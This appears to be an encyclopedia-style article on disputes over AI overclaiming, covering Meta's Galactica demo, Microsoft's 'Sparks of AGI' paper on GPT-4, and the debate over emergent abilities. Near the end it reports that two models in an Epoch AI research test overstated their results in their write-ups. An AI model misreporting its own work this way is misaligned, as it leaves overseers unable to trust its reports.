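# r/MachineLearning and the disputes over AI hype since Galactica

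## The forum and the withdrawal of Meta's Galactica demo

r/MachineLearning is the forum for machine-learning research on Reddit, a discussion site whose users post links and text, vote on them and argue underneath. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, a directory entry with rough figures, puts its membership at about 3.1 million and describes the audience as data scientists and machine-learning engineers. Most of them joined before 2024, and the forum has since grown by fewer than 100,000 people a year. Its notice to visitors sends beginners to r/learnmachinelearning, career questions to another forum, and talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level ability) to r/singularity.

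From late 2022, researchers on r/MachineLearning and elsewhere argued about overclaiming, which means stating more about a system's abilities than the evidence supports, in the case of large language models. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers tune the parameters by having the model predict the next piece of text, or token, across an enormous collection of writing. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares this to a fill-the-blank guessing game. A model that predicts well can also write, by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

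This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text the user supplies. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

In machine learning, hallucination means fluent output that is false or invented, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. The Oxford scholars Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell say language models hallucinate because they do not distinguish fact from fiction and will answer almost any prompt.

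Meta put Galactica, its language model for science, online on 15 November 2022 and took the public demo down on 17 November. When scientists tried it, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November, and the word "hallucination" had not yet reached the mainstream, according to VentureBeat (2023). Researchers argued about Galactica mostly on Twitter, under their own names.

### What Meta built and what it promised

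*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) described five models ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Developers of general models had mostly scraped the web for training text, but the Galactica team bet on quality. It assembled 106 billion tokens of scientific material, including 48 million papers and abstracts along with textbooks, encyclopedias, code, protein sequences and chemical formulas, and trained the models on it for just over four passes.

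They also added special markers to the text. One pair enclosed each citation, written as the paper's title and an author's surname, so that a user could type half a sentence and then the opening marker, and the model would fill in a reference. Another pair enclosed worked solutions, which taught the model to write out intermediate steps before answering.

Galactica's headline scores were good for 2022. The team asked for 434 well-known equations by name and marked the results by hand. Galactica got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Galactica scored 41.3% and DeepMind's Chinchilla 35.7%. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Galactica scored 20.4% and Google's PaLM, which had more than four times as many parameters, scored 8.8%.

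The same paper includes results that qualify these scores. Without the step-by-step marker, Galactica and Chinchilla were level on MMLU mathematics. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra mathematical training, reached 33.6% on MATH. Chinchilla was also well ahead of Galactica in subjects that depend on recall, such as college biology (79.9% to 68.8%). These qualifications don't make the scores misleading, but nearly all the scores concern short answers that are right or wrong, whereas Meta offered the public long-form writing. The paper's one direct test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, which beat the rival open models, though Taylor and colleagues called the result low.

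Galactica's developers wrote that a single neural network for scientific tasks would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". In publicity quoted by VentureBeat, Meta promised that Galactica could summarize academic literature, solve mathematical problems and "generate Wiki articles". According to The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier*, the website also said that training on more than 360 million citations in context enabled the model to suggest references and help users discover related papers.

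The team did have evidence for that last promise. They tested whether the model could name the right paper for 644 machine-learning concepts, 110 concepts from other sciences, and 1,869 passages from real papers with the citation removed. They compared it with a conventional keyword search and a neural search system that they had tuned for the task.

| System | Machine-learning concepts | Other scientific concepts | Passages from papers |
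|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Tuned neural search | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Galactica beat search by a wide margin, and Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that language models might replace the store-and-retrieve approach altogether. But accuracy counts only the hits. A search system picks from an index of real papers, so even its misses exist. The largest Galactica model missed on nearly two thirds of the passages, and nothing in its design forced a miss to be a real paper. (Some misses were presumably sensible alternatives to the paper the author had cited, so the figure is a little harsh.)

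### Why the references were false

Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later told Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that citation had worked really well. He said the team had raised the sampling temperature to 0.7 for the demo to get better prose, which made the references worse.

Temperature controls how strictly a program keeps to the model's most probable tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. With the temperature near zero, the program takes the most probable one every time. At 1, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. In between, it raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, rescales them to add up to 100%, and draws from the result. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes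 these to roughly 69%, 26% and 5%, so the program picks one of the two less probable tokens nearly a third of the time.

Random sampling does little harm in ordinary prose, because several words often work equally well and the variety makes the text less wooden. But a paper's title has only one correct wording. If each of a title's ten tokens has a 95% chance of being correct, the whole title will be correct only about 60% of the time, and one that goes wrong halfway through still reads like a title.

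That mechanism is real, but a test in the paper's appendix suggests there is also a deeper cause. The team asked a 6.7-billion-parameter model for the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods and sorted the answers by how often each paper appeared in the data. For papers with at least 500 mentions, the model was right 78.6% of the time and invented nothing. For papers with a single mention, it was right 13.8% of the time, named a real but wrong paper 31.7% of the time, and invented one 54.5% of the time. Taylor's contrast between the research and the demo implies that this test ran at a lower temperature than the demo. The larger models probably invented fewer papers, since the team found that smaller models made up title-based references more often. Still, a model can't reliably recall a title it has barely seen, and its training leads it to produce something that looks like a title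 anyway.

The team trained a second version of the 6.7-billion-parameter model that identified each paper by an alphanumeric code instead of its title. For the single-mention papers, invented citations fell to 3.5%, but correct answers also fell, to 1.8%, and almost all the rest were real papers unrelated to the question. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they gave more accurate results, and noted the trade-off. It isn't clear that this was the wrong choice, since a reader can expose an invented title by looking it up but has to read a real paper to find out that it is irrelevant.

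Meta disclosed the problem in its technical documents, which were more modest than the launch. In the model card, a short technical description still available on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, Meta warns that the model is "often prone to hallucination", that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this, and that the problem is worst for less-cited concepts. The paper lists a layer for verifying output as critical future work.

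### The critics' tests

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and posted the results in a thread, which Vice reported in *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. Some of the references named real researchers but pointed to papers and code repositories that did not exist. Black expected such text to slip into real submissions, so that scientists would be cited for work they never wrote and later papers would copy the error. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes" and thought a warning label would not prevent it.

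The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) collected other reactions from the same days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, had Galactica write a Wikipedia-style article about him and judged 85% of it false. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training data, so it has no access to truth. Bender and Chirag Shah had published a related case against using language models as search engines in March 2022, eight months before the demo. They held that people looking for information need ways to explore and make sense of it, which a system that only generates an answer does not provide. That objection would apply even to a more accurate Galactica.

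Others mocked Galactica. AI Weirdness asked the model how many giraffes had flown on a lunar mission and concluded that it was not helpful. In a round-up by The Algorithmic Bridge, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested not naming a model after the Encyclopedia Galactica unless the model could serve as a trusted source.

These tests are weak measurements, because each critic chose the questions and posted the striking answers, and nobody counted how often Galactica was right. But they fit the appendix figures fairly well. A specialist checking a model asks about a narrow field or a living researcher, and the model did worst on such topics because they have few mentions in the data. Working scientists would also most want help with these topics, since everyone in a field already knows its 500-citation papers. The critics' sample was therefore biased towards the use that Meta was advertising.

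Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, separately complained that the demo returned no results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", which Vice attributed to automated filters. Taylor later confirmed to Lambert that the team had used a list of blocked words, and acknowledged that it also caught harmless uses and offended people. The filter was meant to prevent offensive output, but it shut whole areas of research out of a tool for organizing science. It blocked "AIDS" even though the model's training text included 21 million abstracts from PubMed, the medical literature database.

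MIT Technology Review blamed Meta's hubris and said big technology companies had a blind spot about the limits of language models, according to the opening of its report, which is preserved in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, took a middle position in its commentary *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. It praised the technical work and saw both exciting uses and a risk of large-scale fakery, but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo's release. This seems the fairest of the contemporary verdicts, because the dispute was more about a release than about a piece of research.

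### The defence, and the comparison with ChatGPT

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the model's loudest defender. When the demo came down, he wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The Decoder reported the more serious argument that Galactica resembled a driving assistant in a car, a convenience for someone who is still doing the driving. Authors who used it would still write papers with real science in them. The Next Web objected that this argument covers only honest users, because people who spread misinformation do not say where they got it.

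Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, conceded more, telling VentureBeat in 2023 that people had mistaken a research project for a product, that the gap between expectations and the state of the research was too big, and that Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations and should have issued a guide to responsible use. Pineau also maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Its lead of 26% to 21% on TruthfulQA weakly supports that claim. It is also hard to blame the public alone for the expectations, because Meta itself had listed the tasks the model could do.

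Taylor has been harder on the team than Pineau was. In a November 2023 statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor wrote that eight overstretched people had "lost situational awareness" and released "a base model without checks". They had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo and assumed good faith. They also wanted to learn what scientists would ask, which would have helped with later training. Taylor complained that journalists instead "queried it outside its domain", which is true of the lunar giraffes but less true of Marcus's test, given the promise about Wiki articles.

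Even so, Taylor told Lambert that the criticism was "obviously overblown". Lambert, who also works on language models, agreed, because the field had not yet formed conventions for what a demo should look like. Taylor also hinted that the demo came down for reasons outsiders would find astonishing, but declined to give them. Pineau said Meta wanted to make sure nobody was misled into relying on it. Until someone says more, the usual explanation, that criticism on Twitter led Meta to withdraw the demo, is plausible but incomplete.

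The best evidence for "overblown" is the success of ChatGPT, which came out two weeks later with the same fault. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its announcement and called it challenging to fix. When a user asked ChatGPT for vaccine disinformation, it cited a nonexistent study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, according to Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. ChatGPT still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, VentureBeat reported.

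The comparison with ChatGPT shows that hallucination alone was not enough to make a language model fail. Meta promoted Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, where a false reference defeats the purpose, while people could use ChatGPT for many tasks that don't involve references. Taylor credits the chat interface with much of ChatGPT's success, and thinks that a company with Meta's reputation at the time, when people still had the 2016 election in mind, could not have started the boom with any model. Taylor also doubts that further training on human feedback would have saved Galactica.

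The comparison doesn't show that the critics were wrong. They had said that the output was unreliable and would mislead people, and a large audience is no evidence against either claim. The Scientific American article, whose author had also objected to Galactica, made the same charge against ChatGPT, so the critics were not applying a double standard. They do look overconfident about the size of the danger. Marcus called Galactica a potential "tipping point" for misinformation, yet taking down the demo removed very little. Meta left the models available to researchers, and anyone can still download the largest from Hugging Face.

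The episode had a clearer effect on Meta's next release. When the company announced Llama, its general-purpose language model, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun said that when Meta had made Galactica available to everyone, people "told us this was going to destroy the fabric of society". About a week later, someone got around the restriction by posting a download link on the message board 4chan. By July Meta was offering Llama 2 for commercial use.

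### Hallucination after Galactica

Four years later, models still hallucinate, and the leading ones differ widely in how readily they do it. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, which lets a model either answer or admit that it does not know. In November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the firm reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

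One way around the scarcity is retrieval, in which a program fetches real documents for the model to draw on. Taylor and colleagues had themselves expected that even larger models would need it for fine-grained facts, such as the sequence of a particular protein. Mittelstadt and colleagues would go further and confine language models in science to converting accurate source material from one form to another. Under that rule, a scientist could have asked Galactica to summarize a paper they already had, but not to write a Wiki article without source material.

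## The claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence

In March 2023, four months after Meta withdrew Galactica, OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft had spent months experimenting with an early version. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published the same month, they argued that it was reasonable to view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". They wrote that it came "strikingly close to human-level performance" on tasks from mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology.

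Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning theorist, led the fourteen authors, who included Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee. According to a New York Times report that Khaleej Times republished, Bubeck and Lee were unsure how to describe what they had seen, and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. The version of GPT-4 the team used handled only text, and OpenAI had not yet tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation.

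"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The paper used "AGI" to mean a system at the human level, The Decoder reported.

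### How the team tested GPT-4

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In a 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck explained that the team mostly made up its own tasks and judged the answers itself, because the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and their questions might have been in its training data. Google had hidden a code in one benchmark, BIG-bench, so that people could tell whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

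The best-known task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a rough but recognizable unicorn, and Bubeck was confident that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for it to copy. The researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the picture a unicorn again, which it did. This second step is the better evidence, because the model had to find the head in a list of coordinates to put the horn in the right place.

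The team asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid's standard proof starts by assuming that there are finitely many primes, then multiplies them all together and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the list must be missing a prime. GPT-4 turned this into verse, and Bubeck was astonished. But Euclid's proof appears in many textbooks, so this was mainly a test of writing verse.

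A harder problem, adapted from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerned a function g for which every x has exactly one partner y satisfying g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. GPT-4 had to show that g(x) is never more than x². The proof starts by supposing that g(x) is more than x² for some x with partner y. If g(y) were at least y², then g(x) + g(y) would exceed x² + y². That sum is never less than 2xy, because (x − y)² can't be negative, so y could not be the partner of x. Hence g(y) is less than y², which makes y its own partner. The condition is symmetrical, so x is also a partner of y. That gives y two partners, which contradicts the condition. GPT-4 took this route but skipped the step with x² + y² and muddled its variable names. The team called the proof correct, though a strict examiner would have asked for more.

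Bubeck said GPT-4 passed mock interviews for engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta on LeetCode, a site for practising programming interview questions, and beat every human user on the Amazon one. He also called this slightly misleading, because an interviewer assumes that a human candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. A more careful test used 100 problems that had appeared on LeetCode after GPT-4's training period. GPT-4 solved 38% of them at the first attempt, about the same as human users.

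The team also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Psychologists test it in children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket. Jaiswal's *No, GPT4 (RLHF'ed) Does Not Pass The Sally-Anne False Belief Test* reproduces the Microsoft version, in which Alice saves a photo in a shared Dropbox folder and Bob quietly moves it. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look in the original folder because she had no reason to expect the move. Bubeck told the podcast that he could not really distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's.

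### The failures the team reported

GPT-4 was bad at planning. In Bubeck's favourite example, the task is to change a single digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, to reach a different total, such as 615. Changing the 3 won't work, because the first product would have to be 48, which is not a multiple of 7. Changing the 7 won't work, because it would have to become 16. Changing 21 to 22 adds another 27 and gives 615. A person solves this by trying options and discarding them. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random, then kept making mistakes as it justified the wrong answer.

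Bubeck and colleagues blamed the way the model writes, one token at a time, without being able to go back. The same problem made GPT-4 unreliable at sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 when it had to answer immediately. The team then told it to write down every intermediate step, which gave it the working memory it otherwise lacked. Accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200.

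### The objections

Outsiders could not repeat the tests because they never had the early version. Microsoft said the public GPT-4 was less powerful, which may well be true, but it also meant that no failure of the public model could count against the paper. The two versions seem to have differed. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the Microsoft team reported 82%, while OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 67% for the released model (the two teams may also have prompted it differently). Some results did carry over, such as the right answer to the Dropbox question, which the public model gave Jaiswal.

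Another concern was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data. Marcus, who had also tested Galactica, argued that this made the paper's central claim untestable and called the paper a press release "masquerading as science".

Contamination certainly affected some of GPT-4's results. Horace He gave the released model easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, narrowed the drop to about a week in September 2021, the month the training data ended. A mostly Microsoft team later confirmed the pattern in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), where accuracy on easy problems fell from 81% to 12% after the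 cutoff.

The Sparks paper anticipated this objection by using invented tasks and recent LeetCode problems. This is a good answer for the unicorn task but a weaker one for LeetCode, where users post questions from real interviews, so a new posting may be an old question. OpenAI found a quarter of the HumanEval exercises in GPT-4's training data, but leaving them out lowered the score only from 67% to about 66%. Narayanan and Kapoor had a low opinion of OpenAI's method for detecting overlap, which looked for exact matches to short fragments and would miss a question with the names or numbers changed.

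Even a new question can be easier for a model if it resembles familiar text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested the released GPT-4 on simple mechanical tasks and varied how common the task or the text was. Because these tasks follow fixed rules, the variation should have made no difference.

| Task | What the team varied | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
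| Decoding a simple cipher | How probable the answer was as a sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How probable the answer was as a sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Which variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding text in a cipher | How probable the original sentence was | 21% | 11% |

In one case, GPT-4 had to decode a message by shifting each letter back 12 places, a cipher much rarer online than a shift of 13. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." McCoy and colleagues did not deny that GPT-4 might show sparks of general intelligence. They objected that tests designed for people reveal what a model shares with people but miss weaknesses peculiar to the model.

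The examples were also selective. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, objected that the theory-of-mind claim rested on a few anecdotes, and tested 15 models on six sets of questions. In multiple-choice form, GPT-4 got 79% on everyday social situations and 70% on Sally-Anne stories. On stories about social blunders, the best model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. The models also did worse when the researchers changed a story so that nobody in it could be fooled, for example by making a mislabelled container transparent. The public GPT-4 did better on Jaiswal's changes to the Dropbox story. It handled a renamed folder and an offline laptop, but seemed to fail when Bob made the folder private.

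Bubeck defended hand-made tests by arguing that a fixed benchmark can't easily measure creative work, because a film review that differs from the reference answer may be the better review. His argument has some merit, and one good unicorn does prove that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn. But comparing GPT-4 with humans requires knowing how often it succeeds, which a collection of examples can't show. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concedes in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal, and that it might not satisfy the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Ece Kamar, a co-author, told the New York Times that the behaviours were "not always consistent".

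Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-author of the Clever Hans paper, quoted that concession when he accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Lee replied to the suspicion by describing his own path from scepticism to frustration and "maybe even fear". The GPT-4 paper also dwelt on the model's failures, which a pure advertisement would hardly have done. The investment makes independent testing more important, even though it doesn't show that the results were wrong, and the team could not offer such testing. Thais (2024) defined AI hype in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* as claims without support from reproducible research or rigorous theory. Thais counted the GPT-4 paper's claims about reasoning as hype, and as more pernicious than those about Galactica, which critics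 had quickly debunked.

The last dispute was about the meaning of AGI. Marcus asked whether a calculator, or the 1960s chatbot Eliza, might also count as an early yet incomplete version. Wired's *What’s AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) found no concrete definition of the term. Bubeck answered that general intelligence does not require a system to handle every environment, or any of them optimally, since people do neither. GPT-4 could discuss almost any topic, use tools and reason, so he was content to call it "lowercase" AGI. It was not "uppercase" AGI because it remembered nothing between sessions and could not easily learn new concepts.

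That position is coherent, but it fits poorly with the definition the team had chosen. The psychologists' fairly short list included planning and learning from experience, and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges that GPT-4 was poor at both, so the word "incomplete" covered weaknesses in two of the listed abilities.

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further than Bubeck. In an article that linked to the paper, they argued that current models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna criticized the article on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Researchers have since tried to define AGI, but no definition is generally accepted. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes one proposal that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do, and another, from 2025, that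 requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes an in-person debate between Bender and Bubeck in March 2025. Bender said that it was an extraordinary claim that language models understand, and that nobody should hide the data needed to check it. Bubeck said that benchmarks can't show understanding and that people have to judge it by probing a system themselves. He ended by calling language models both parrot and spark.

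### Whether the evidence justified the title

People arguing over the paper conflated whether the evidence available in 2023 justified its title with whether the forecast the title implied has come true. The answers can differ, because a premature claim may still turn out to be right.

The evidence showed that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models, and critics mostly did not dispute this. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired that the paper had "some interesting phenomena" and "some really over-the-top claims" (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). The word "sparks" in the title is defensible as a metaphor. The abstract is harder to defend because it put GPT-4 close to human level on all the tasks it listed, and the team's measurements fell far short of supporting that.

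Bubeck later moved to OpenAI, where colleagues made an overstatement in October 2025 that was much easier to catch. It concerned the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. According to eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Bubeck posted on 12 October that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" one Erdős problem by discovering that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Finally, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bubeck's post was accurate, but Weil's no longer made clear that GPT-5 had found existing solutions.

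Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post came down, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

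The correction was quick because the papers were public and the list's owner could explain what "open" meant. Nobody could check claims about the early GPT-4 in the same way. GPT-5's literature search was still worth reporting. Bloom thought it impressive enough without exaggeration, and Galactica had invented references in the same kind of task, finding obscure papers.

### What models have done since

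"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" made only a loose forecast, that GPT-4 was a first step towards increasingly general systems, which might need a new approach beyond predicting the next word. On the podcast, Bubeck suggested a more specific test, whether a model could prove theorems that humans did not know how to prove. GPT-4 could not, and he said a model that could would leave "just no ambiguity". He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. He thought it plausible but not certain that a model would prove new theorems.

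Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of experts surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

Models have now passed Bubeck's test. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be mapped onto the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously in both directions but never smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean. Contamination can't explain the result, because there was no earlier disproof to memorize.

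Scores on hard benchmarks have risen just as sharply. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Longer tasks more directly test planning, GPT-4's great weakness. The testing organization METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were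 doubling about every 3.6 months.

The direction of the forecast was right, and progress came faster than most sceptics expected. The survey respondents were not necessarily wrong, since they were asked only about scaling, and developers have also trained models to reason at length and work as agents. A mathematics score is also not enough to determine whether a model is AGI. In 2023 Bubeck identified memory and learning as the missing pieces, and FrontierMath measures neither.

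Models have done less well at research that calls for a new idea and has no theorem to aim at. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so it is hard to say how much they invented.

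## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Researchers disagreed about whether anyone could predict what a larger model would be able to do. That argument began in June 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. By this definition, nobody could predict the ability just by extending the trend from the smaller models.

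The claim was surprising because a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is very predictable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. As scale increases, meaning the size of the model, its training data and the computation used in training, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which scores did not improve so smoothly.

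Most of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before a new question, without training the model further. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and the MMLU exam. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) quote scores on three-digit addition that show the typical pattern. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

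The most telling case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had the same basic design but three times as many parameters, so the explanation based on smaller models' results was wrong.

Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a model of a fixed size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did about as well as guessing, possibly because Google trained PaLM on better data.

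If small models don't show what large ones will do, testing small models can't rule out dangers in large ones. Wei and colleagues mentioned hidden vulnerabilities, inadvertent deception and harmful content as risks that might exist only in future models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, added that policymakers need time to prepare for such abilities. The claim that new abilities might appear unpredictably with scale also gave developers a reason to keep building larger models.

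### The mirage argument

In April 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, of Stanford University, replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They proposed that the models improved gradually and that the researchers' scoring method produced the jumps.

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of p. Its loss on that token is −log p, so as the loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the examiner accepts it only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent of one another, the probability of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. An examiner who counts wrong tokens instead will find L × (1 − p) of them on average, which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens,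 the two methods give very different pictures:

| Probability that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The same arithmetic explains why Galactica got paper titles wrong. Someone who tested only three models, with p at 50%, 80% and 99%, would see scores of 0.1%, 10.7% and 90.4%, much like the addition curve above. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

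The example proves that a score can rise steeply without a sudden change in the model. It assumes that p rises smoothly, so it can't prove that this happens on any real task. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. When a model adds two numbers, for instance, one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. If errors cluster in this way, more answers will be fully correct than p^L suggests, and the curve will be less steep.

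Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in another way. A model usually gets a point only if it assigns the correct option the highest probability. If a wrong option stays at 31%, raising the correct option from 10% to 30% doesn't change the score, but raising it to 32% gives the model the full point.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this. On six tasks, they found that loss improved in small models even while scores stayed near chance. They still thought scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. The point about multiple choice is a fair reply, since scoring only the model's top option is also all-or-nothing.

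### How the Stanford team tested it

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. With exact matching, scores jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to reach the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact matching. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as p^L predicts. The rescoring is their best evidence because only the scoring changed between the two curves, although it covers just two tasks and one family of models.

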